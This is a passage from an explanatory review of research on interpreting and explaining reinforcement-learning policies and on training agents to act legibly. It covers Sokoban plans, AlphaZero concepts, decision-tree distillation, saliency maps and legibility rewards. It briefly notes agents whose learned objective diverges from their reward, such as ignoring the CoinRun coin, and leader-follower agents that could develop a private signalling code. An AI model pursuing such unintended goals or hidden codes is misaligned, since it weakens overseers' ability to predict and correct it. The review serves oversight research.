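Editing the channels directly was also better at making the agent choose a different next action than editing along a probe's vector. Edits to the channels for box movements succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for probe edits. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes also give weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't produce it. So even a successful probe may only partly identify what the network uses.

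Once the researchers knew where the plan was, they could work out from the network's weights how it forms. Some weights extend a route one square at a time, and others stop it at walls. A blocked route receives negative values that spread back along it and erase it. When two routes compete for a box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The researchers tested this account by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4. The agent, which had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, then solved a 40-by-40 level.

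This also revealed a small difference between the reward and what the agent had learned. The reward favors short routes by subtracting 0.1 for each step, but the channels do not represent a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because it is the first to connect a box to a target, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. An observer who assumed that the agent counted steps would predict most of its routes correctly but would get this case wrong.

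Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, although they found the same main mechanisms in four networks trained from other seeds. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

### Partners' and opponents' intentions

The networks for chess and Sokoban keep separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers had a good idea of where to look. The whole board was also visible, and the rules involved no chance. Another agent's intentions are harder to find because they are not on the board and researchers need some way to label them.

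Chess provides only indirect evidence that a policy network represents its opponent's plans. McGrath and colleagues could tell from AlphaZero's activations whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network must compute some consequences of the opponent's possible moves. But a threat exists in the position whether or not the opponent has noticed it or intends to carry it out.

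Recent work on multi-agent learning often builds a representation of intentions into the system. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to estimate the probability of each intention on a fixed list, using correct labels from the environment. In Overcooked, one intention is to pick up an onion from the onion pile. A person can read the output directly, but the network can only assign probabilities to intentions on the list, much as Dragan and Srinivasa's observer can only consider a fixed list of goals.

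Choosing what to represent about an opponent is difficult. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods usually define an opponent's intent in advance, for example as its next action or a future state of the environment. Its experiments show that no such definition suits every task. The paper's own method learns how to mix several representations according to which ones help the agent perform. One of these is trained to carry as much information as possible about the agent's own future rewards. This makes it useful for choosing a response, but it may omit intentions that don't affect those rewards, even though a bystander or overseer may care about them.

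Neither approach shows that an ordinary policy network would represent intentions without being trained to. Researchers could test this in Overcooked with the method used in Sokoban. They would train a probe on the network's activations to predict which way the partner will walk, compare it with a probe trained on the raw observation of the kitchen, and then edit the activations to change the prediction and see whether the agent moves out of the way.

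Self-play makes the result of such a test ambiguous, because an agent can predict a copy of itself by computing what it would do in the copy's place. A probe could succeed even if the network had no representation of the partner as a separate agent. Testing the same probe with partners from other training runs, which follow different conventions, would help show whether the network has such a representation.

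### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probing for human concepts cannot find ideas that humans don't have, and those are the ideas that make a move like AlphaGo's move 37 hard to anticipate. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to people.

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. In each one, AlphaZero's search had examined a line of play it preferred and others it considered worse. The researchers assumed that some concept explained the preference, and looked for a direction v in the network's activations that was more strongly present along the preferred line. In mathematical terms, they minimised the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, subject to

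v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred line and a worse one. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum keeps most of v's entries at zero, so that the concept contains as little irrelevant information as possible.

Schut and colleagues kept only the directions that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero with a set of example positions, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not consistently account for them better than human games did.

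They also checked that such directions can affect play. When they strengthened the direction for a known human concept, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. This supports the method, but they ran the test only on human concepts, not on the new ones.

The students were four of the world's best players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

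These percentages are based on few puzzles. Each player saw 36 or 48 over the three stages, so probably 12 or 16 per stage. If so, the four players improved by five, three, two and one puzzles, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so some of the improvement may have come from learning AlphaZero's general style. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and some players mentioned that move in their comments but chose another.

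In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, inviting a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The seemingly wasted move drew the pawn forward, which weakened the shelter of Black's king, and a queen sacrifice several moves later depended on that weakness. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster, whose score on this concept rose from zero out of four puzzles to two out of four, called the idea clever.

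The lesson on another concept, playing for space while behind in material, failed. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in another puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero often share ideas but prioritise them differently. For example, human players learn early to bring the king to safety, while AlphaZero may leave it in the centre if the position allows.

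The study is the best evidence here that people can learn some superhuman strategies. However, the players learned from examples, and nobody had to put the concepts into words. Grandmasters may absorb a pattern they could not explain to a beginner, so their success does not show that an ordinary overseer could understand the same strategy.

Showing that a strategy *cannot* be translated is harder. The 97.6% of directions that failed the teaching test are weak evidence, because many may have been noise or have applied only to a single position. The pawn concepts that McGrath and colleagues could not find are not evidence, since people already understand them. The uninterpreted channels in Sokoban might make sense to someone who studied them for longer. All of these methods detect simple, mostly linear patterns, so they would miss a concept the network stores in a more complicated way, whether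 or not people could grasp it.

The amount of calculation involved is a better reason to expect a limit. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot acquire AlphaZero's computing capacity, although people may be able to learn ideas it has found using that capacity. Some moves may be best only because a long sequence happens to work, and not because of a general idea. A grandmaster could check every step afterwards and still be no better at predicting AlphaZero's move in the next position.

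## Restating a policy as rules, programs or example scenes

The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves without anyone putting its ideas into words. People who work with a learned policy may want a more explicit account. Researchers can provide one without reading the network's activations, either by imitating the policy with a decision tree or short program or by picking out a few scenes that show how it behaves. But the account is separate from the policy, so someone who studies the account may form false beliefs about the policy.

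*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 34 works that imitate an opaque policy with a readable one, half of them using decision trees, and 54 that learn an understandable policy from the start.

### From a network to a decision tree

A *decision tree* chooses an action by asking yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as "is the ball to the left of the paddle?" Training a tree to imitate a network is a form of *policy distillation*. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a popular method called VIPER. It needs a trained network and its action values Q(s, a), the total reward the network expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. VIPER repeats four steps:

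1. Play some games and record the states that come up. The network plays the first batch, and the latest tree plays each later one.
2. Label every state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the states from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a sample from this collection, favouring states where a mistake would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. The tree has to play the games itself because its mistakes lead to states the network would rarely reach, and it must learn what to do in them.

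The weight of a state in the third step is

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of following the network's own choice. If the network expects 20 points from its choice and 19 from the worst action, the weight is 1. If the worst action would leave only 5 points, the weight is 15, so the state is 15 times as likely to enter the sample. In the Atari game Pong, a perfect score took a tree of 769 nodes (questions and final actions) with this weighting and 7,967 nodes with an older method that treats all mistakes alike.

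| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. However, the Atari tree took seven numbers as input, such as the ball's position and speed, while the network took the screen image.

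*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep VIPER trees are explainable but not interpretable. A reader can look up the questions that led to a particular action, but the whole tree is too large to work through mentally. A tree with 769 nodes, for example, has 385 paths from the first question to an action. Some of this size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

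Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer could check. The toy Pong tree had played perfectly in 50 test runs, but a logic solver found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not have this fault. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree, and the solver proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses.

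### Trees for a whole team

Distilling a team is harder because the trees have to work together. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first tried IVIPER, which applies VIPER to one agent at a time while its teammates keep their networks. Because no tree is trained alongside the other trees, they may not coordinate once they replace the whole team.

MAVIPER grows the team's trees together, one level at a time. Before it adds a question to one agent's tree, it predicts what the other agents' finished trees would do. It ignores situations where too many of them would choose the wrong action, because one agent's correct move helps little if its teammates fail. It also changes VIPER's weights, averaging the harm from an agent's worst mistake over the actions the other agents might take.

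In one test, two defenders had to cover two targets while an adversary tried to reach the real one without knowing which it was. Against an adversary controlled by a network, the original network defenders covered both targets in 90% of episodes. MAVIPER's trees, limited to four levels of questions, did so in 76%, and IVIPER's in 32%. The two MAVIPER defenders mostly used the positions of different targets, while both IVIPER defenders concentrated on the real one, which also made that target easier for the adversary to identify.

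Distillation also seems to have removed the adversary's ability to work out the real target from its opponents' behaviour. Against the network defenders, the network adversary reached the real target in 62% of episodes and the MAVIPER adversary in 40%. No tree adversary succeeded in more than half of its episodes against any defenders. Milani and colleagues suggest that a small tree may be too simple to capture the relevant details of the defenders' behaviour. Someone who studied the tree instead of the network would therefore underestimate how much the network adversary can infer.

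When only one agent used a tree of up to six levels, performance stayed above 75% of the network's in most settings. Milani and colleagues assume people can read trees this small but did not test this.

Decision trees can also be trained directly, without imitating a network. In *Towards interpretable policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning tasks*, Crespi, Custode and Iacca trained trees for a team of 12 agents in a battle game. An evolutionary algorithm varied the questions in each agent's tree, and reinforcement learning chose the action at each leaf. Across ten runs, the best team from each run eliminated all its opponents in 1% to 98% of test episodes, and seven of these teams did so in more than 90%. The opponents moved at random, so this is a weak test of skill.

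One of the evolved trees has 27 nodes and can be described in words. The agent moves up and left around the enemy's flank, attacks most enemies next to it, and usually retreats from one directly above it. The tree also has a flaw that an observer could easily miss while watching games but can find by reading the tree. When allies crowd both the agent's own area and the area to its left, the agent attacks to the left without checking for an enemy there. Training reached this leaf so rarely that the action there is effectively random. Understanding the team still requires working out how 12 such trees interact.

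### Searching for a short program

A program can be more compact than a tree because it can use loops and named concepts. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) expresses chess tactics as logical rules. For example, a fork is a legal move after which the moved piece attacks two different enemy pieces. Rules learned from 1,297 moves by beginners imitated beginners better than random moves did, but random play is a weak baseline, and each rule applies only in some positions.

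A program can also replace the policy. The same paper trains a network to write programs for a robot in a grid world, in a small language with commands such as "move" and "while the way ahead is clear". The network did at least as well as an earlier method on five of six tasks, and tried 28 to 63 programs per task, compared with 295 to 30,278 for the earlier method. However, the network had first trained on 50,000 existing programs.

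*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) tests program search on 14 games involving skills such as pursuit and avoidance. Results were best when a coding agent proposed the overall structure of a program and an exhaustive search filled in the details. The search alone did better than the coding agent alone, and it ran on a laptop. A game developer can edit the resulting program directly, which is nearly impossible with a network's weights.

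The programming language limits which programs the search can find. The language in *DiPRL* (2026) has only if-else choices, so the method may produce a readable but inferior program when a task needs a loop. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) notes that language models can search without a specially designed language but tend to choose poor numerical settings, so it tunes those settings separately.

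Short code isn't necessarily easy to understand. Both *DiPRL* and Krishnan and colleagues leave testing their programs' readability with people to future work.

### Choosing scenes to show

People can also learn about a policy from recordings, but they don't have time to watch thousands of games. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir published in 2018, selects the moments when the choice of action matters most. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives its measure of a state's importance:

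I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

For a policy that always takes the action it values most, this is the same number as VIPER's weight. Suppose a simulated car assigns these values in three situations:

| Situation | Value of best action | Value of worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, straight road | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| The motorway exit it needs | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Obstacle just ahead | 45 | −100 | 145 |

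A summary with room for two scenes would show the obstacle and the exit, each with a few moments before and after. If the car met many obstacles, they could fill the whole summary. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids this by comparing each new scene with the most similar one already in the summary and keeping the more important of the two.

A large gap between the values of the best and worst actions means that some action would be disastrous, but not that only one action is good. Suppose swerving left around an obstacle is worth 45, swerving right 44 and driving straight on −100. A scene of the car swerving left is good evidence that it avoids obstacles, but a viewer may also expect it to go left next time, when a slight change in the situation could send it right.

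*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that such measures favour extreme situations, where the agent risks doing very badly. These situations are useful to see when the stakes are high, but they show little about routine behaviour. Agents of very different ability may also act alike in the most critical moments, so *I Don't Think So* (2021) compares two agents by showing situations where they disagree.

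The ranking also depends on the agent's value estimates. An agent like the one that ran past the coin in CoinRun may assign almost the same value to collecting the coin and ignoring it. HIGHLIGHTS would then probably leave out the scene where the agent ignores the coin, which is the one people most need to see.

### Testing what a heat map seems to show

A *saliency map* colours the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One way to make one is to blur each small region in turn and measure how much the output changes. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 11 papers that relied on such maps for a total of 46 claims about game-playing agents. Only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence.

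The researchers tested several claims by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball score from behind. The map for a trained agent was bright around the gap, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for it. But when the researchers reflected the wall to move the gap, the bright area did not follow, so the agent had not learned to aim for gaps in general.

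In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. The agent did depend on the score somehow. When the researchers falsified the display, it earned less, usually because it died earlier. But the map looked much the same whether a falsified score did a lot of harm or only a little, so it could not show how the agent used the score. The researchers also thought that nearby enemies looked brighter on the map than distant ones, but they measured practically no relationship between distance and brightness, even when they moved the enemies closer or further away.

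These tests used one type of agent in two games, so they don't show that every saliency map misleads. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by experiment.

### Do explanations help people predict?

An explanation can satisfy people without helping them predict the agent's actions, so a good study measures both satisfaction and prediction. In *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), participants studied nine examples with explanations of why an agent had not chosen certain actions. They then predicted its actions in other states without help. Those who had seen explanations from an existing method were right 68.62% of the time. The study compared three kinds of explanation only with each other, so this figure does not show how much any of them improved predictions.

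*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) addresses that problem by asking 29 participants to predict an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. It also examines whether people predict worse when the explanation contains invented details, an important risk when a language model writes it. People may do better on the second guess because they have had longer to think, so the comparison between types of explanation is more informative than the overall gain.

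To understand a team, people also need to know who does what and in which order. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) summarises an episode as a diagram of completed tasks, with arrows wherever one task must come before another. Tasks without a connecting path could have happened in either order, because each robot acts on its own observations and the robots share no clock. The system also answers questions. Asked "When do agents 2 and 4 do task C?", it might reply that task A must be complete and that task B *may* need to be.

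In two user studies, these diagrams and answers significantly improved people's ratings of understanding and satisfaction and their accuracy on questions about the agents. Boggess and colleagues prove that a diagram matches the episode it summarises, but the next episode may go differently. To show likely future behaviour, they suggest simulating many episodes and presenting a representative diagram, such as the most common one.

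Other studies measure people's decisions or trust rather than their ability to predict the agent. In *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), explanations made 26 players of the negotiation game Diplomacy more willing to choose the better strategy or less willing to choose the worse one in at least 43% of cases. A persuasive explanation could have this effect without helping people predict what the agent will do next. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an earlier experiment in which seeing an agent's critical states helped people trust it to an appropriate degree. Appropriate trust helps people decide when to take control, but they could have it without being able to predict individual actions.

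### When 99% agreement is not enough

*Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches the policy it describes. For a tree, researchers can measure it as the share of states in which the tree and the policy choose the same action:

F = Σ_s d(s) × 1[tree(s) = π(s)]

Here d(s) is how often state s comes up, and the bracketed term is 1 if the actions match and 0 if they don't. The result depends on which states come up, and every disagreement counts equally.

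Bastani and colleagues prove that a policy that agrees with the network more often can perform much worse. In a version of their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, 99 steps from either end. A trapdoor one step before the left end leads to a reward of 300, and the right end gives slightly less than 300. The network walks left and takes the trapdoor. A tree that always goes left agrees with the network in 99 of the 100 squares it visits, but walks past the trapdoor and earns nothing. A tree that always goes right agrees in only one square and earns almost the maximum.

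Opponents make this problem worse. Suppose a tree agrees with a policy in 99% of the positions from ordinary games, and all the disagreements involve one unusual formation, such as the rings that KataGo misjudged. An opponent who steers play into that formation can make those disagreements decide every game. Someone relying on the tree might miss a real weakness in the policy, or attribute to the policy a weakness that only the tree has, like the fault in toy Pong.

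Milani and colleagues froze their trees and trained new networks to beat them. MAVIPER produced the least exploitable tree defenders at every depth tested. This result is useful if the trees will be deployed, but it does not show whether they share the weaknesses of the original networks. Researchers would have to test the trees and the networks against the same adversaries to find out.

A tree with one action at each leaf also cannot represent a mixed strategy. In the game with two sites, a tree that always chooses B matches the equilibrium attacker's most likely action, but a defender can stop every attack by guarding B. For policies that randomise, a fidelity measure has to compare action probabilities.

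### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards?

On one side of this dispute, Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) for using interpretable models in the first place. The best argument for this is that a tree can replace the network if it matches it everywhere, and otherwise the explanation is wrong in places its users may not know about.

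Deploying the tree avoids the problem, because a proof about the tree then applies to the system in use. The tree is also much faster to check. Bastani and colleagues took under three seconds per state to measure how far the inputs to the Atari tree could change without changing its action. On a comparable neural network, a tool designed for such networks took between 12 and 649 seconds for each of four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

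One argument for accepting opaque policies is that policies restated as trees or programs often perform worse or become too complex to read. MAVIPER's defenders lost 14 percentage points, and the running robot's tree needed nearly ten thousand nodes and still scored below the network. None of the trees or programs described here comes close to playing Go or six-player poker at a professional level. An explanation can also be useful without being complete. For example, a mechanic who wants to know why a robot keeps stopping at one doorway only needs an explanation that is correct for that doorway, and can test it by changing the doorway.

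If a three-node tree balances a pole as well as a network does, there is little reason to deploy the network. The choice is harder when the policy must use camera images. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that recent interpretable methods often rely on a neural network to find the objects in an image before the readable policy acts on them. A car with such a system could have a correct rule for stopping for pedestrians and still fail to stop because the network didn't detect one.

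## Training agents to behave legibly

The reward in ordinary reinforcement learning has no term for an observer, so designers who want legible behaviour have to add one. The term they choose affects what the agent learns. Suppose a delivery robot leaves a lift and has to reach one of two neighbouring offices. If designers reward it for revealing its goal, it will keep close to the wall on that office's side. If they reward it for steps that a teammate can predict, it can take any route the teammate has learned to expect. If they penalise irregular movement, it may make the same circuit past both doors on every trip, even though nobody can tell which door it will stop at. If they penalise it for departing from human habits, it will go where people usually walk.

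Any of these routes may be longer than the direct one, so legibility usually reduces task reward somewhat. The benefit depends on the observer. In most of the experiments below, the observer was a program that reasons about the agent just as the designers assumed, but people may reason differently.

### Rewarding actions that reveal the goal

Strouse and colleagues' information bonus measures how much, on average, an agent's actions reveal about its goal. Other methods model what an observer would believe after each action. Persiani and Hellström (2021), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, describe earlier work that includes the observer's beliefs in the agent's own beliefs.

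A simpler method judges each action separately. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, use a framework called the *policy-legible Markov decision process*, or PoLMDP. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task with states, actions and rewards.) The designer first computes the action values Q_g(x, a) of an agent that pursues goal g optimally. The legible reward for goal g, leaving out a scaling constant, is

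r_leg(x, a) = exp(Q_g(x, a)) / Σ_h exp(Q_h(x, a))

where the sum covers all the possible goals h. This is the probability that an observer with no earlier opinion would give to g after seeing this one action.

Suppose an agent wants a gold apple and there is also a red one. Stepping right is worth 9.0 for the gold apple and 8.8 for the red. Stepping up is worth 8.5 for the gold and 6.5 for the red. An ordinary agent steps right. The legible reward is about 0.55 for stepping right and 0.88 for stepping up, so a PoLMDP agent tends to step up, which lowers its task reward by 0.5.

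The agent maximises the legible reward instead of the task reward, which enters only through the Q-values, so in principle it could collect more reward by staying where its actions best reveal its goal. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that it is hard to guarantee that such an agent will finish its task. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in a maze, where the legibility reward needed another reward term to produce a proper policy, one that is sure to reach the goal.

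Liu and colleagues keep the task reward r and add a bonus for improving the observer's belief:

r′ = r + β [D(before) − D(after)]

Here D measures how far the observer's belief is from the truth, before and after the action. It is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. As written in the paper, D would be infinite whenever the observer gave any probability to a wrong goal. Swapping the two distributions fixes this, and D becomes −log of the probability the observer gives the true goal. If an action raises that probability from 1/4 to 1/2, the bonus is β log 2, or about 0.69β.

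These bonuses add up to the total change in D, so an agent cannot collect them indefinitely by moving in circles. With four equally likely goals, the total is at most about 1.39β before discounting. Because discounting makes later rewards count for less, it gives the agent a reason to reveal its goal early.

In the main test, a leader and a follower had to reach the same one of four exits from a maze, and only the leader knew which. In one example, the leader's shortest route leaves two exits equally plausible for five steps, so the follower takes a detour and the pair needs 18 moves. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the pair needs 16.

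With β at 0.01, the pair averaged a score of 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the best alternative, in which the agents learned independently. Part of this gap may come from the follower's explicit goal inference rather than from the leader's legibility. Setting β to 0 removes the legibility bonus, so a comparison with that case isolates its effect better. Without the bonus, the follower identified the exit in fewer than 70% of games and needed nearly half the journey to do so. As β increased, its accuracy rose to nearly 100% and the time it needed almost halved. But at β = 0.1 the task score fell significantly, even though the follower's predictions were still improving. With two other learning algorithms, a small bonus raised the success rate by only about 5 and 10 percentage points.

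The follower in this maze was a program that learned the true exit after each game and updated its model of the leader. The two could therefore have developed a private code, such as "one step left means exit B", and the bonus would have rewarded it. Pairing leaders with followers from other training runs would have revealed such codes, but Liu and colleagues did not do this. Their study also had no human participants.

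### Legible leaders in foraging and pursuit

Faria and colleagues extended PoLMDP to teams. They first train all the agents to maximise the ordinary team reward. Then they freeze some agents and train the rest on the legible reward, so the legible agents learn to act alongside teammates who pursue the ordinary reward. Each agent has access to the others' actions during training, but afterwards it acts without that information.

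The experiments simulated teams of two. The leader knew the order of the targets, and the follower had to infer each one from the leader's actions. The leader followed the ordinary optimal policy in half the runs and a legible policy in the other half. The follower's policy was optimal for whichever target it inferred.

In the foraging task, the team had to collect six items of food, and both agents had to be at an item to pick it up. The experiment used seven grid sizes, from 5 by 5 to 20 by 20, with 250 runs per size for each kind of leader. Both kinds faced the same layouts and sequences of items. The layouts mixed isolated items with clustered ones, which are harder to tell apart.

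On grids up to 8 by 8, followers of a legible leader inferred the next item half a step to one step sooner on average, compared with about 8 to 17 steps sooner on the three larger grids. On a larger grid, the leader has more room to choose a distinctive route, and an ambiguous route can mislead followers for more steps.

Faria and colleagues call this improvement significant on every grid, but they report p = 0.08 for the smallest, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Their test statistic for that grid corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008, so the 0.08 may be a misprint.

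Teams with a legible leader also finished significantly sooner on five of the seven grids. The exceptions were the 5-by-5 grid, with averages of 38 and 39 steps, and the 8-by-8 grid, with 54 and 55. On average, the legible leader's detours therefore never added more steps than the follower's quicker inference saved.

In the pursuit task, two hunters had to catch seven prey in a set order. Each kind of leader had 200 runs on each of three grids.

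| Grid | Steps to catch all prey, ordinary leader | Steps to catch all prey, legible leader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | about 113 | about 90 |
| 15 by 15 | about 135 | about 135 |
| 20 by 20 | about 315 | about 315 |

Followers of a legible leader identified the next prey about 1 to 2.5 steps sooner on the two smaller grids, but on the middle grid they did not capture it any sooner. On the largest, followers needed about 41 steps with either leader. Faria and colleagues suggest that an ordinary leader's direct pursuit gives the prey less chance to cluster, which offsets the advantage of signalling. They propose that a leader could signal while the prey are spread out and switch to direct pursuit once clusters form.

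The pursuit experiment, presented as a test of legibility between teams with opposing aims, shows how a detour hinders the hunters during a chase but not how revealing their plan to an enemy would. The prey moved to stay as far as possible from all the hunters, without inferring which prey would be targeted next. An opponent that read the hunters' signal could warn the target or move it to safety.

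The choice of follower also favoured the method, because the follower used Bayes' rule to infer the target from a known list, much like the observer assumed in the legible reward. A person might consider different targets or disagree about which routes are efficient.

### Making a trained policy more legible

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, leave training alone and change how the trained agent chooses its actions. The agent has several trained policies and is currently following one of them, π. Its adjusted value for an action is

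Q_leg(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α log P(π | s, a)

where P(π | s, a) is the probability that an observer who sees action a in state s gives to the correct policy. The method does not need a goal location, so it also works for policies that run indefinitely, such as a patrol.

With four candidate policies, an action that fits all of them equally gives the correct one a probability of 0.25 and has a penalty of 1.39α. An action that raises this probability to 0.9 reduces the penalty to 0.11α, so the agent will give up as much as 1.28α in expected reward to take it.

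Persiani and Hellström tested this in tunnels with patches of four colours. The agent earned 1 point for each step on its own colour and lost 10 for hitting an obstacle, which also ended the episode. The results are averages over 200 episodes.

| Weight α | Share of available reward collected | Observer's probability for the correct policy | Tunnels completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
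| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 87% |

A designer who looked only at average reward could miss how much training for legibility increased collisions. The largest weight on legibility reduced the reward collected only from 0.80 to 0.75, but it raised collisions from 1% of tunnels to 13%. Even the smallest weight raised them to 5%. At α = 5, the agent will give up as much as 6.4 points for clarity, which is over half the penalty for a collision.

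The agent became more legible mainly by avoiding other colours. It collected 29% of the reward available to the other policies at α = 0 and 11% at α = 5. When α was high, it avoided the other colours so strictly in some layouts that it never reached its own.

The observer in these tests used the agent's own Q-values. *The Mirror Agent Model*, by Persiani and Hellström, generalizes this design into an architecture where the observer model has the same structure as the agent's. Comparing the goals in the two models measures legibility, and comparing the plans measures predictability. However, its legibility results are the ones from the tunnels. Its only user study tested which steps of a plan a robot should announce in words. People guessed the robot's goal much sooner when it announced the most informative steps than when it went through the plan forwards or backwards. This result supports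 modelling a listener, but it does not show that people can read the agent's movements.

### Why exaggeration needs a limit

A formula that rewards clear signals can keep rewarding more exaggerated ones after they stop helping people. Dragan and Srinivasa found this in *Generating Legible Motion*, where their program maximises a legibility score by starting with the most predictable path and repeatedly bending it in whichever direction raises the score most. With two goals and a simple cost function, bending the path further from the wrong goal always raises the score, so the path can become arbitrarily strange.

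They therefore added a limit, C(path) ≤ β, where C is the cost of the path as the observer sees it. To find a good value of β, they showed people slow videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals, and kept the data from 297 participants. Each participant saw one of seven paths and stopped the video when confident about the goal. Earlier correct answers scored more.

All the paths with a limit of 20 or more scored significantly better than the direct path. The average score was highest at 40 and did not fall significantly at 80, 160 or 320, but the distribution of scores changed. With the most exaggerated path, people either guessed almost immediately or waited until the end, which suggests that the middle of the path confused them.

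In a second study, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They named a goal, rated their confidence, and said how strongly they believed that the robot was going to neither goal. Confidence was highest at a limit of 40, lower for the direct path and lower again for the most exaggerated one than at 40. People also believed much more strongly in "neither goal" at 320 than at 40. (Dragan and Srinivasa give p = 0.45 for one of the comparisons of confidence, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.02, so this is probably a misprint.)

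These studies used human observers, so they provide better evidence about human confusion than any of the simulations above. The value of 40 applies only to this dot, this scene and this way of measuring cost, so a designer would have to find the limit again for a different robot.

Exaggeration also causes problems that a limit on path length would not prevent. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle to the scene, their program moved the path closer to it than people would expect, because that helped distinguish the goals. If the true goal lies between two others, bending the path either way suggests a wrong goal, so the direct path is the most legible.

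A robot can also exaggerate only when its intention is unclear. Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith, in *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments*, do this for a robot that has to pass someone on the left or the right. It scores each short movement by

(1 − λ) × P(side | movement) + λ × P(movement | side)

The first probability measures legibility and the second measures predictability. The weight λ depends on the difference between the two sides' probabilities. With the settings used, λ is about 0.04 when the sides are equally likely, so the robot tries almost exclusively to show which side it will take. Once one side is 50 percentage points more likely than the other, λ is 1 and the robot moves as expected. λ never falls to zero, so predictability always has some weight.

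In simulated encounters that began on a collision course, the robot showed early which side it would take. When there was no conflict, it went straight, while several rival methods made unnecessary detours. The other agents were programs that either went straight or avoided collisions by a fixed method. The robot used a planner with hand-written rules rather than a learned policy, but a designer could use the same changing weight in a reward.

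### Rewarding actions that teammates can predict

A teammate may need to know an agent's next action even when the goal is obvious. In TeamReg, a method by Roy, Barde and colleagues, in *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, each agent learns to predict its teammates' actions and to act as they predict. For agent i, the objective is

J_i = (expected reward) − λ₁ Σ_j E_ij − λ₂ Σ_j E_ji

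where E_ij is agent i's average squared error in predicting agent j's action. The λ₁ term makes agent i a better forecaster, and the λ₂ term makes it easier to forecast.

The experiments added TeamReg to MADDPG, a standard algorithm for training teams, and compared results over ten training runs per method. They also included a version with only the λ₁ term.

| Task | MADDPG | Learning to predict teammates only | TeamReg |
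|---|---|---|---|
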